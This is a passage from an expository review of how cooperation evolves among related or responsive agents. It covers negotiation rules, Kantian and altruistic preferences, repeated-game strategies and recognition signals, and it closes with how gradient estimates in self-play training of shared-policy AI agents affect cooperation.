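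Negotiation can therefore lower or raise parents' effort. In one of Taylor and Day's examples, each of two parents gets a payoff of z/(z + 1) − x², where x is its own effort and z is their total effort. Parents that cannot respond to each other put in 0.233 each, although both would do best if each put in 0.348. If each parent responds to the other's effort with a slope of −0.5, the stable effort is 0.149. With a slope of +0.5, it is 0.296.

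The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Ito, McNamara and colleagues (2016) accept that infinitely many rules can be stable at once when individuals do not vary in quality, which is the case Taylor and Day considered. If some partners are stronger than others, negotiations settle at different points, and a rule has to do well at all of them.

Many mutants also do exactly as well as the residents. In a population with the rule 0.25 + 0.5y, everyone gives 0.5, and a mutant that always gives 0.5 earns the same 0.75. The two rules behave differently only when they meet an agent that gives a different amount. An agent that gives nothing earns 1 from the unconditional giver, but only 0.5 from the responsive one, which cuts its gift to 0.25.

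### Why exact matching is different

André and Day argue that one point on the curve is special. The usual test of stability assumes that mutants are too rare to meet each other. But unrelated mutants do meet occasionally, and these meetings can decide the outcome when mutants compete against a stable rule.

In the earlier population with the rule 0.25 + 0.5y, a mutant with the rule 0.0555 + 0.9y gives 0.51 when it meets a resident, and the resident gives 0.505. The mutant earns 0.7499, almost the same as the 0.75 that residents earn from each other. When two mutants meet, each responds strongly to the other's giving, so they settle on 0.555 and both earn 0.802. A resident also gains a little from meeting a mutant, but earns only 0.765. Mutants therefore earn more than residents on average once they make up about 0.3% of the population.

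This works because the resident rule sits at a peak, where the payoff is almost flat. A small deviation therefore barely lowers a mutant's payoff against residents, while the gain from meeting another mutant grows in proportion to the deviation. André and Day show that every stable rule has this weakness except those with a slope of exactly 1 at the settled gift. With that slope, each partner matches any change by the other, and the settled gift is the best one for both. A responsiveness of 1 then has the same effect as a relatedness of 1, as the formula for the stable altruism weight (α) implied.

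The simplest rule of this kind, the "mirror rule", is to open with the best gift and then return exactly what the partner gives. An agent with any other rule ends up earning the same from a mirroring partner as from its own kind, because the mirroring partner matches its gifts. Two mirroring agents earn the maximum, so mirroring does better at any share of the population unless the other rule also settles on the best gift.

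It is less certain that evolution would find this rule. Taylor and Day point out that selfish mutants can also invade a stable rule by hurting the residents more than themselves. In their simulations, with 45,000 individuals and up to a million generations, cooperative negotiators mostly prevailed, and contributions rose above the level that agents without responses would reach. Earlier simulations by Wahl and Nowak had shown only a slight drift towards strong responses. André and Day attribute this to how those simulations generated mutants, since small random changes almost never produce a slope of exactly 1 with the right intercept. In their own simulations, they added perfect reciprocity by hand, as 1% of all mutations, and it then spread. They argue that copying is biologically simple and should arise often. This is plausible, but their simulations aren't evidence for it because they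 built it in as an assumption.

The result also needs interactions long enough for partners to settle and for an agent's response at one moment to predict its later responses well. For a limited set of strategies, however, *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* finds that uncooperative strategies can always invade, even though a generous strategy earns the maximum against its own kind and is stable against small changes.

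André and Day find that selection favours slower responses (inertia) when agents make mistakes. If each agent closes only part of the gap between its own gift and its partner's last gift in each round, say a tenth, the pair will still end up matching each other. One misjudged gift then causes only a small disturbance, while a lasting change in the partner's behaviour eventually gets a full response.

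### Responses that come with a motivation

The stable rules form a curve because the slope and the settled amount can evolve separately. In an animal, a single hormone or motivation may determine both. *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009) modelled behaviour as the pursuit of such motivations, which leaves far fewer combinations of slope and settled amount for selection to act on.

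Akçay's *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses* gives the example of two unrelated capuchin monkeys that can share food. Receiving an amount y raises a monkey's payoff by √y, and giving x reduces its payoff by x². Each monkey inherits a value β and adjusts its giving to maximise its own payoff times (its partner's payoff)^β. A monkey with β = 0 is selfish and gives nothing. A monkey with a higher β acts as if it weighted its partner's payoff by β times the ratio of its own payoff to its partner's. When it receives more food, it therefore cares more about its partner and gives more in return. Here, as in any donation game, a monkey with a fixed altruism weight would give the same amount however much it received.

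Each value of β now implies both a gift and a responsiveness. In this example, selection favours a little more generosity if ρ is greater than β, where ρ = (1 + β)/(4 + β/4). When β is 0.1, ρ is 0.27, so selection raises β. When β is 0.6, ρ is only 0.39, so selection lowers it. ρ equals β at 0.3246, the stable value that Akçay reports. Unrelated monkeys then get 84% of what the best possible exchange would give them, while selfish ones get nothing.

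Van Cleve and Akçay give a general version of this argument. There is a threshold of responsiveness above which selection favours extra help and below which it doesn't. Selection leads to a certain amount of help if the mechanism puts agents above this threshold at slightly lower amounts and below it at slightly higher ones. The threshold is lower for relatives, so their help rises further before selection stops favouring more.

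With full siblings (r = 1/2) in the food-sharing example, the balance moves up to β = 0.76, and responsiveness rises from 0.32 to 0.42. Relatedness therefore promotes cooperation both directly and by making partners more responsive. The siblings earn almost 99% of the maximum, compared with the 93% they would earn with fixed gifts that follow Hamilton's rule.

### Groups that are not clones

Biologists have long argued over when evolution should produce behaviour that is best for the whole group. Gardner and Grafen (2009) concluded that this happens only when the group's members are clones. Akçay and Van Cleve (2012), in *Behavioral Responses in Structured Populations Pave the Way to Group Optimality*, showed that sufficiently strong behavioural responses can also produce such behaviour in groups that are not clonal.

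In their model, a group has n members, and a little more help costs the helper c and gives b to each of the other members. Helping increases if

b/c > [1 + (n − 1)rρ] / [(n − 1)(r + ρ + (n − 2)rρ)].

When n = 2, this condition matches the one Van Cleve and Akçay derived for pairs from the repeated donation game. In larger groups, the n − 2 term adds the effect of third parties. When my relative helps more, the other members respond by helping more too, and I benefit from their help as well as my relative's. I also help more in response to my relative, which reduces my net benefit.

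As an example, take a group of five in which each unit of help gives 1 to each of the other four members, and an agent that gives x units pays x²/2. The group does best if everyone gives 4 units. The condition predicts the following:

| Relatedness r | Responsiveness ρ | Help each member gives | Payoff of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
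| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| any | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | any | 4 | 8 |

Half siblings that respond moderately get 94% of the best possible payoff. The payoff reaches its maximum if either r = 1 or ρ = 1.

The table takes ρ as given, but a mechanism that produces ρ = 1 has to evolve first. Akçay and Van Cleve studied prosocial preferences as one such mechanism and found that they sustain the maximum group benefit only at certain levels of relatedness and under certain ecological conditions. In the case that Akçay plots, selection moves towards the group optimum only above a threshold of relatedness, which lies between about 0.26 and 0.40 depending on how strongly contributions complement each other. Group members in this case must be more closely related than half siblings, though they needn't be clones.

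The mathematics looks secure. Lehmann (2022), in *Hamilton's rule, the evolution of behavior rules*, rederived the condition by a different method, control theory, and generalised it. The open question is which mechanisms real animals have and how responsive these make them, and this is hard to answer.

### Repeated games

Many interactions never settle on an amount. The partners cooperate or defect, see what happened and meet again. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, so that a pair plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Even with a simple donation game in each round there are endlessly many strategies, but four of them come up constantly:

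- **Always-defect** means defecting in every round.
- **Tit-for-tat** means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last action.
- **Generous tit-for-tat** is the same, except that the agent sometimes cooperates after its partner has defected.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** means cooperating at first, then repeating one's last action if the partner cooperated and switching if the partner defected.

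Two agents that play tit-for-tat cooperate in every round and earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. A defector that meets one of them gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists rare defectors if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ has to be above 1/3. If δ is 0.8, a pair plays five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat agents then earn 10 each, and a defector paired with a tit-for-tat agent earns 3.

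Each act of cooperation still lowers the actor's payoff by 1 in the round in which it happens, so defecting would be better in that round alone. Cooperation raises the actor's total payoff because, with probability δ, there is a next round in which the partner returns it. Hamilton's rule, applied to single acts between strangers, would predict no cooperation here.

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two partners defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the pattern. In very long games with occasional errors, each earns 1 per round on average instead of 2. Generous tit-for-tat ends this cycle by sometimes forgiving a defection, but an agent that forgives too often becomes worth exploiting. In the donation game, defectors stay at a disadvantage as long as the probability of forgiving is below 1 − c/(δb), which is 58% in the example.

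Win-stay, lose-shift repairs a mistake in another way. After an accidental defection, the injured partner switches to defecting, while the other, who did well by defecting, continues to defect. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperating. However, an agent with this strategy cooperates with a persistent defector every other round, so the strategy resists always-defect only if δ(b − c) > c. In the example, this requires δ to be above 1/2.

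### How defectors come back

Tit-for-tat resists defectors, but it can't keep out agents that cooperate unconditionally. As long as everyone cooperates and nobody makes mistakes, the two strategies behave identically. Both earn 10, so selection favours neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Retaliation makes a difference only when a defector appears. With δ = 0.8, a defector earns 3 from a partner that plays tit-for-tat and 15 from one that always cooperates. Once more than 58% of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors average more than the 10 that cooperators earn from each other, and they start to spread. Unconditional cooperators never earn more than tit-for-tat players, but their growing share removes the protection that tit-for-tat provided.

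A population of defectors can also be replaced. An agent that defects in the first round and then copies its partner will always defect among defectors, so it too can become common by drift. When tit-for-tat meets this suspicious version of itself, the two take turns cooperating. The tit-for-tat agent earns about 3.9, while pairs of suspicious agents earn nothing, so cooperation can return.

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) studied how far this problem extends in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*. Their model allowed any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. Such a machine moves between a limited number of internal states depending on what the players do. They found that every strategy has neutral mutants, which other strategies can then invade, and they call these two-step takeovers indirect invasions. Their populations kept switching between cooperation and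 defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. Repetition alone, which many had considered a powerful route to cooperation, produced little of it.

Van Veelen and colleagues and André and Day both found that mutants can open a niche for defectors by changing behaviour without changing what the pair settles on, but the two papers differ in how much cooperation survives. André and Day's claim that perfect reciprocity is the stable end point excludes these neutral mutants and covers only agents that respond to the previous round alone. When they let several strategies coexist in their simulations, neutral mutants appeared and defectors followed. The defectors then gave mirroring agents an advantage again, so perfect reciprocity persisted at an intermediate frequency. Van Veelen and colleagues allowed far more strategies, which makes their pessimism about repetition alone more convincing,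 at least where mistakes are absent.

Mistakes can block drift because they expose differences between rules that otherwise behave the same. If an agent using win-stay, lose-shift accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators then get lower payoffs than the rest of the population and can no longer become common by chance.

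### Repetition with a little assortment

Van Veelen and colleagues found a more general remedy in population structure. When they combined repeated games with only a little assortment, selection favoured high levels of cooperation, and the successful strategies were conditional.

The example with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8 shows why so little assortment is enough. A rare tit-for-tat agent in a population of defectors loses 1 when it meets a defector and earns 10 when it meets its own kind. Its average payoff is 10r − (1 − r), which is positive if r is above 1/11. In a single round, cooperators would need r above 1/3. Repetition makes meetings between cooperators so valuable that their average payoff can be positive even if they meet defectors most of the time.

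Assortment also slows the return of defectors. At r = 0.1, a rare defector meets another defector a tenth of the time, and it can spread only if at least 68% of the population cooperates unconditionally, compared with 58% without assortment. The threshold rises to 86% at r = 0.25, and above r = 1/3 defectors can't spread even if nobody retaliates. At r = 0.1, then, cooperators can invade defectors directly, while defectors can still return only after a long run of drift.

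Agents' policies can produce the assortment r without kinship or geography. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025), which uses the same b and δ, agents can leave their partners and look for new ones. Agents with one of the strategies stay with partners who share it and leave defectors. Because the cooperative pairs stay together, defectors looking for a partner mostly find other defectors as defectors become more common. Assortment therefore grows as the number of defectors rises.

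## What changes when agents cannot observe each other's policies

In the fishing lake, a spiteful agent did well because its selfish partner knew about the spite and fished less. If agents cannot see each other's preferences, an agent with an altruism weight (α) of −1/2 still fishes harder than a selfish one, with effort 4.5, but its partner expects another selfish agent and stays at 4. The spiteful agent earns 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish agents earn from each other, so spite can no longer spread.

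The siblings in the joint project show the same effect. When their contributions are substitutes (k = −0.5), a rare mutant with weight α = 0.228 does better than ordinary siblings (α = 1/2) if its weight is visible. If its weight is hidden, the mutant averages 0.635, while ordinary siblings earn 0.645. When contributions are complements (k = 0.5), ordinary siblings earn 1.68, and a mutant with α = 0.772 averages 1.74 if its weight is visible and 1.62 if it is hidden.

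When partners can't observe an agent's weight, a mutation in that weight changes the mutant's own action. It changes the partner's action only if the partner carries the same mutation, which happens in a fraction r of meetings. Partners without the mutation don't react to it, so responsiveness (ρ) is zero. The stable weight is then r, and agents act as Hamilton's rule predicts for single actions.

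An agent can hide its policy while its behaviour remains visible. An agent that plays tit-for-tat, for example, needs to see only its partner's last move. In the models below, an "action" can be a complete plan for a long game, including responses to everything the partner does. Partners can react to each step of the plan as it happens, but not to the plan itself.

### A preference that mutants cannot beat

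Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences selection would favour if agents could inherit any continuous utility function, and not just an altruism weight. Agents in their model know how likely they are to meet each type, but not which type they have met. The type that stands out is one they call *Homo moralis*, which chooses its action x to maximise

(1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x),

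where y is the partner's action and w is the material payoff. The first term is what the agent actually earns. The second is what it would earn if its partner did likewise, and κ is the Kantian weight, named after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while an agent with κ = 1 pays no attention to what its partner really does.

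Alger and Weibull proved that the stable Kantian weight is κ = r. In the test for evolutionary stability, a rare mutant that takes action z among residents that take action x earns, on average,

(1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z).

A resident with κ = r chooses its action to maximise this same expression. Residents therefore already do what would be best for a mutant, and a mutant that does anything else earns less than they do. This holds whether the mutant is altruistic, spiteful or committed to one action, because its partners never learn its motives.

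If the residents have some other preference that leads them to a different action, some action z gives a rare mutant more than the residents earn, so a mutant that always takes z can invade. This part of the theorem assumes that such mutants can arise and that the residents have only one equilibrium action among themselves. The first part assumes that the Kantian's best reply is unique, and it doesn't cover mutants that behave just like the residents.

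In the joint project, two Kantians contribute as much as two altruists whose α equals their κ. With κ = r = 0.5, they contribute 0.545 if contributions are substitutes and 1.2 if they are complements, the same as under selection on actions. Siblings with hidden weights contribute the same whether they have altruism weights or Kantian weights, whereas the type of weight affected the result when siblings could see each other's weights.

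Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, proved a more general equivalence for populations divided into small groups with some migration between them. When preferences are hidden, a preference can resist every mutant if and only if the strategies its carriers use in equilibrium could resist every mutant strategy if strategies were inherited directly. We can therefore predict behaviour without knowing the preferences behind it.

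In Alger and Weibull's model, selfishness is stable if agents meet at random and selfish agents have a unique best reply. If relatedness r is positive, mutants can usually invade a selfish population, but only if a Kantian with κ = r would act differently from its members. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 3 each, while a lone defector earns 7 and its partner 2. Kantians always defect here if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between those values they randomise, so siblings with κ = 1/2 cooperate two thirds of the time. If r is below 1/4, selfish agents and Kantians with κ = r both defect, so selection favours neither.

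### How hidden types can still meet their own kind

Carriers of a rare preference can meet each other more often than chance would predict, even when nobody can see anyone's preferences. One reason is kinship, since siblings may inherit the same preference without knowing it. Alger and Weibull add that new values often arise within one group, whose members then tend to deal with each other.

One example is a business school where a teacher changes the ethics course. In a class of 100 students, 40 adopt the new ideas, and graduates choose a business partner from their own class half the time. The probability that a student with the new ideas has a partner who shares them is then 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2, even though nobody chose a partner for their ethics. Students elsewhere almost never hold these ideas, so r is also about 0.2.

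If graduates can see which class a partner comes from, the model predicts a κ of 39/99, or about 0.39, towards a classmate and zero towards anyone else. The same person can likewise be quite moral in the family and selfish in the market. Agents who can't see each other's preferences can therefore still favour some partners over others, as long as they can see a label that is informative about r.

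When neighbours also compete with each other, a mutant benefits less from helping relatives if they then take places that its own offspring would have had. Alger and colleagues found that κ therefore has to be applied to reproductive success, which accounts for this competition. When they expressed the stable preferences in terms of material payoffs, these usually included a further concern for neighbours. This concern is spiteful if the risk of conflict with other groups is low, because neighbours are then rivals, and altruistic if the risk is high, because they are then allies.

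### Kantians and altruists

In the donation game, a Kantian helps if κb > c and an altruist helps if αb > c, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them play. More generally, when both partners take the same action and the weights κ and α are equal, the two types agree on whether a small change would be an improvement. They can disagree when the partners act differently or the change is large.

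Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with a game suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two agents each choose A or B. If they choose the same option, neither earns anything. If they choose differently, the one that chose A earns 2 and the other earns 1. In a country where everyone chooses A, nobody earns anything.

A selfish visitor to this country chooses B, which earns the visitor 1 and the host 2. An altruist with α = 1 does the same. A full Kantian (κ = 1) instead follows the rule that would give the highest payoff if both agents followed it, which is to toss a coin between A and B. This earns the Kantian only 0.5 on average and the host only 1. The hosts would rather meet a selfish visitor, because the Kantian acts as if its partner were also tossing a coin, when its partner always chooses A.

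### Does selection favour Kantians over altruists?

Alger and Weibull's theorem suggests that where the two types behave differently, Kantians should win. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, disputed this with a game in which two agents put effort into a common good. An agent that puts in x while its partner puts in y earns

a(x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) − x², with a = 2^(7/4).

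When r = 1/2, Kantians with κ = 1/2 each put in 1.5 and earn 3.75. A mutant that tosses a coin to choose between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.75124, so it can invade.

The mutant has a tiny advantage because the efforts are substitutes. The common good is worth slightly more when one agent puts in 1.45 and the other 1.55 than it is on average when both put in 1.45 or both put in 1.55. Two mutants that each toss their own coin to choose between these amounts will choose different ones half the time, and so get this benefit. A Kantian that considers an effort of 1.55 imagines its partner at 1.55 as well, so it never takes the benefit into account.

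Akdeniz and colleagues suggested repairing the theorem by admitting only mutants with concave utility functions. This excludes their own mutant, which likes 1.45 and 1.55 equally and everything in between less. A follow-up paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023), accepts that the theorem holds as stated. The theorem's definition of equilibrium doesn't let agents randomise over the available actions, unless the randomised choices themselves count as actions.

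In the second paper, they object that the definition of stability has a loophole. A stable type must earn more than a rare mutant in every equilibrium, which is automatically true if there are no equilibria. In their game, altruists have no equilibrium without randomising when the efforts are stronger substitutes, and neither do Kantians once the efforts are strong enough substitutes. Under the theorem, Kantians still count as stable against altruists, although there are no payoffs to compare.

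To close the loophole, one can let agents randomise, but then one has to decide what it means for the partner to "do likewise". Akdeniz and colleagues consider two meanings:

- The partner ends up with the same action. Kantians who reason this way sometimes behave differently from altruists with α = r, but mutants can then invade them. In the example, the altruists themselves can invade.
- The partner uses the same probabilities. No mutant can earn more than Kantians who reason this way, but every equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = r.

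The same choice arises if agents can take on different roles. Suppose an agent earns 4 times the larger of the two efforts minus the square of its own, and a coin toss that both agents can see decides who will work harder. With r = 1/2, altruists with α = 1/2 put in 3 and 0, and average 7.5. Kantians who imagine their partner making the same effort put in 2 and 1, and average only 5.5. The effort of 1 is wasted, since it would matter only if the partner also put in 1. A rare agent of either type in a population of the other averages 6.5, so altruists can invade Kantians, but rare Kantians among altruists die out.

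Altruists can also get stuck on the worse option in a coordination game. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both choose the first option, 3 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Altruists who are all choosing the first option may stay there, because an agent that switches alone helps nobody. A Kantian with κ above 1/3 would switch. A mutant that always chooses the second option earns 3r on average, so it can invade the altruists if r is above 1/3.

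The critique weakens the claim that selection favours morality over altruism, but it weakens the prediction of behaviour much less, because both sides judge a population by whether a rare mutant would earn more by behaving differently. Alger and Weibull also use the second meaning of "do likewise" in their own treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, where their Kantians choose probabilities. Under that meaning, their Kantians resist mutants but often cannot be told apart from altruists.

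The theorem leaves out mutants that behave like the residents, which may be a more serious gap for the prediction. In their first paper, Akdeniz and colleagues construct a mutant that behaves like the residents only while it is vanishingly rare. Once it has even a small share of the population, it can act slightly differently and earn more than they do. Even mutants that always behave like the residents can help other mutants invade, as unconditional cooperators help defectors in repeated games.

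### What people can observe about each other

Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that hidden preferences explain human morality. People are better than other animals at working out what others want, so if morality came from relatedness and hidden preferences together, humans would not be the obvious species to have it. People also behave morally towards strangers, whose relatedness to them is zero. These observations are suggestive, but they don't establish how much our ancestors knew about each other's motives in the interactions that mattered for the evolution of morality.

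Laboratory experiments offer some support for the theory. Alger and Lehmann cite one by Levy and Lo in which people who knew nothing about each other's preferences behaved as predicted by Hamilton's rule for small changes in actions. In another, by Van Leeuwen and Alger, people seemed to have a mix of Kantian concerns and concern for others. Alger and Lehmann caution that such experiments pay people in money, and preferences over money can differ from preferences over reproductive success. The experiments also measure current preferences, which are only indirect evidence of how preferences evolved.

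### Kantian towards one's own type

If agents can recognise each other's types, the outcome depends on how they can use that information. Alger and Lehmann compare three cases for agents that inherit a Kantian weight.

When types are hidden, the weight κ settles at relatedness, r. Alger and Weibull showed that a population at this weight resists mutants. Alger and Lehmann add that small mutations will lead a population there if the weight has little effect on relatedness and contributions are not very strong complements.

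When types are visible but each agent applies the same κ to every partner, the stable weight is (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ), the same as for altruists. This weight is below 1 unless the partners are certain to share a type.

When types are visible and agents can adjust κ to their partner, each agent inherits two weights, one for partners of its own type and one for everyone else. Alger and Lehmann prove that no mutant can invade if the first weight is 1 and the second is ρ, or zero if ρ is negative. With these weights, agents are fully Kantian towards their own type, whatever the value of r.

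The proof treats a mutant's meetings with other mutants and its meetings with residents separately. Two residents already earn the most that two agents taking the same action can earn, so mutants can't do better among themselves. When residents meet mutants, they use the weight that would be stable if everyone met at random, which is 0.219 in the joint project with complements. A mutant does best against such a resident by having the same weight, which earns it 1.37, while residents earn 2 from each other. Mutants could easily exploit residents that applied κ = 1 to everyone, but these residents are cooperative only with partners that cooperate in return.

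For full siblings in the joint project, the different assumptions lead to the following contributions:

| What siblings can see and do | Substitutes (k = −0.5) | Complements (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden, altruists or Kantians | 0.545 | 1.200 |
| Altruism weights visible in half of all meetings | 0.502 | 1.384 |
| Altruism weights always visible | 0.470 | 1.591 |
| Kantian weights visible, same κ for every partner | 0.519 | 1.333 |
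| Kantian weights visible, κ adjusted to the partner | 0.667 | 2.000 |

The contributions in the last row are the best possible for the pair, and strangers would make the same ones. Seeing a partner's type therefore reduces cooperation among altruists whose contributions are substitutes, but it produces full cooperation if agents can also treat partners of their own type differently.

Alger and Lehmann could not show that evolution would lead to this outcome from another starting point. The usual methods for tracing gradual change require payoffs to change smoothly, but even a very small mutation makes its carrier a different type, so residents suddenly treat it as an outsider.

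### Partial observation and mimicry

Real agents often know their partners' policies only in part. In the second row of the table, both siblings' altruism weights are visible in half of their meetings and hidden in the rest, and the siblings know which kind of meeting they are in. The stable weight is then 0.342 for substitutes and 0.636 for complements, between the value for hidden weights (0.5) and the values for visible ones (0.228 and 0.772). A mutant's partners can react to its weight only half the time, so the stable weight still departs from the action-level prediction, but by less than when weights are always visible.

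Errors matter in a different way when agents use what they see to recognise their own type. Alger and Lehmann liken their third case to a "secret handshake", an idea they trace to Robson (1990) among others. In a population of defectors playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a rare mutant might give a signal and cooperate only with partners that return it. It loses nothing to defectors, because it defects against them, and it earns 2 whenever it meets another mutant. If recognition is perfect, this type can spread from any starting share, even if agents meet at random.

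Suppose now mutants recognise each other 80% of the time and mistake a defector for one of their own 10% of the time. A mutant loses 0.1 on average in each meeting with a defector. If agents meet at random, mutants do worse than defectors until they make up about 7% of the population. With relatedness above 1/17, they can spread even when very rare. Without any recognition, rare cooperators would need relatedness above 1/3, so even an unreliable signal greatly reduces the relatedness cooperation requires.

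Mimics, which give the signal but never cooperate, are a greater threat. In a population where everyone else uses the handshake honestly, a mimic receives help 80% of the time and earns 2.4, while honest agents earn 1.6 from each other. Mimics therefore spread, and agents can no longer learn anything about their partners from the signal. When all agents give the signal, those that help in response to it spread only if rb > c, the same condition as when types are hidden.

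The fully Kantian siblings are vulnerable in the same way. If contributions are complements and a selfish mutant passes for a resident, its partner contributes 2. The mutant's best reply is to contribute 1, which earns it 3, compared with the 2 that residents earn from each other. The deceived resident earns nothing. Alger and Lehmann's result depends on residents never mistaking a mutant for another resident.

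Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied agents that meet at random, with preferences that are either visible or hidden. According to Alger and Lehmann, the paper found that when agents can see each other's preferences, a class of preferences that lead to efficient outcomes is stable. Alger and Weibull report that when preferences are hidden, the paper found that stable behaviour has to be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, which means that everyone defects in a single round of the donation game. Mimicry can move a population from visible towards hidden preferences, even if the payoffs and who meets whom stay the same. Recognition can therefore sustain cooperation between strangers only if the signal is hard to give for an agent that doesn't intend to cooperate.

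## When a gradient treats copies as one policy

AI developers often train one policy and run many copies of it, and many programs learn by playing against themselves. When training changes the policy's weights (its adjustable numbers), every copy changes in the same way. In biological terms, each mutant always meets its own kind, so relatedness (r) is 1 and copies should learn to cooperate fully. They often learn to defect instead, because the usual ways of computing a gradient leave out how the change affects the partner.

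### Three gradients for one game

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in the donation game, and its partner cooperates with probability q. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent earns 3q − p on average. The gradient is the change in this payoff per unit of p, and it depends on whether q changes too:

- If the partner's policy stays fixed, the payoff changes by −c = −1. This is the independent gradient.
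- If the partner is a copy that changes in the same way, then q = p, the agent earns 2p, and the payoff changes by b − c = 2. This is the shared-policy gradient.
- If the partner carries the same change with probability r and otherwise stays fixed, the payoff changes by rb − c = 3r − 1, so cooperation increases exactly when Hamilton's rule holds.

Adjusting softmax scores instead of p itself multiplies all three gradients by p(1 − p), which changes their size but not their sign.

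In other smooth games, the gradient is the marginal effect of one's own action plus r times that of the partner's action. The no-drift condition sets this same sum to zero. In the fishing lake, copies that follow the independent gradient end up at effort 4, while copies that follow the shared-policy gradient end up at 3.33, the best common effort.

Even the shared-policy gradient reflects only the effects of small changes in the policy. In the coordination game where altruists could get stuck, agents earn 1 each if both choose the first option, 3 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Copies that choose the second option with probability p each earn 3p² + (1 − p)² on average. The slope of this payoff is 8p − 2, which is negative when p is below 1/4. Copies that start there learn to choose the first option, although they would earn three times as much if they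 all switched to the second.

### Sharing weights is not enough

A learning program doesn't have the payoff formula, so it has to estimate the gradient from play. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for this. It multiplies the reward by the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to p, which is 1/p for cooperating and −1/(1 − p) for defecting. The average of these products over many games estimates the gradient.

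If two copies each cooperate half the time, the numbers are +2 and −2, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 1's reward | Reward credited to copy 1's action | Reward credited to copy 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −6 | 6 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
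| Average | | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If the program credits each copy's action only with that copy's own reward, the estimate is −1, the independent gradient. Pooling both copies' experience doesn't change this estimate, because copy 2's experience also gives −1. The copies have the same weights, but each makes its own random choice, so copy 1 is no more likely to receive help in the games where it cooperates.

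The last column contains the missing effect. If the program also credits copy 2's action with copy 1's reward, the estimate becomes −1 + 3 = 2, the shared-policy gradient. Crediting each action with the sum of both rewards gives the same estimate. If the program gives the partner's reward a weight of α, the estimate is 3α − 1, so in this game α has the same effect as relatedness.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proved that the two ways of including the partner are equivalent in any symmetric game. Two copies of a policy earn the same on average, so the program can replace one copy's reward with the average of both without changing the gradient. In a zero-sum game, the two rewards cancel and the gradient is zero.

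Aghajohari and colleagues added this self-play step to a method that trains an agent against an opponent that responds as well as it can. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the step learned tit-for-tat. Agents trained without it learned suspicious tit-for-tat, which starts by defecting, so two of them never cooperate with each other.

Aghajohari and colleagues point out that self-play with shared rewards leads to constant cooperation, so it would not have produced tit-for-tat by itself. Once copies always cooperate, they never encounter a defection, and training no longer affects how they would respond to one. The opponent in the researchers' method provides the reason to retaliate.

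Many systems share weights without sharing rewards. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, all agents use one network and learn from one pool of experience, but each multi-step return is computed from a sequence of a single agent's experience. Pooling gives the network more data but doesn't credit an agent for what its neighbours gain.

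Crediting each copy's action with only that copy's own reward would be enough to favor cooperation if the copies made their random choices together. Suppose that both copies use the same random number with probability m, and so take the same action, and otherwise choose separately. When they choose together, each earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The gradient toward cooperation is then 3m − 1, so shared randomness in training has the same effect as relatedness in evolution.

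### Perturbing whole policies

Evolution strategies are training methods that estimate a gradient without assigning credit to single actions. They add random noise to all of a policy's weights, run the perturbed policies in the game, and move the weights towards the perturbations that got higher rewards. The result depends on which opponents each perturbed policy plays.

Suppose the current policy cooperates half the time, and the program tests one version that cooperates 60% of the time and another that cooperates 40%. Against the current policy, the more cooperative version earns 0.9 and the less cooperative one earns 1.1, so the slope is −1. If each version plays against itself, they earn 1.2 and 0.8, and the slope is 2. If each plays half its games against itself and half against the current policy, they earn 1.05 and 0.95, and the slope is 0.5, which is 3r − 1 for r = 1/2.

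If many perturbed policies play each other in random pairs, a policy's noise is unrelated to its partner's, and the slope is −1 again. Letting each policy sometimes draw itself as a partner makes little difference, because in a population of n policies this happens with probability 1/n, so cooperation increases only if n is below 3. The noise must also be the same for both players when a policy plays itself. If the program draws separate noise for each player and credits each perturbation with that player's payoff, the slope is −1, even though both players started from the same weights.

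### What the replicator equation covers

In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out that the scores of a softmax policy change by the same expression as the shares of variants in the replicator equation. A single learner is therefore like a population whose members each play one of the learner's possible actions. Hennes and colleagues show that the exact match under the natural gradient also holds for discrete updates if the policy is a simple table.

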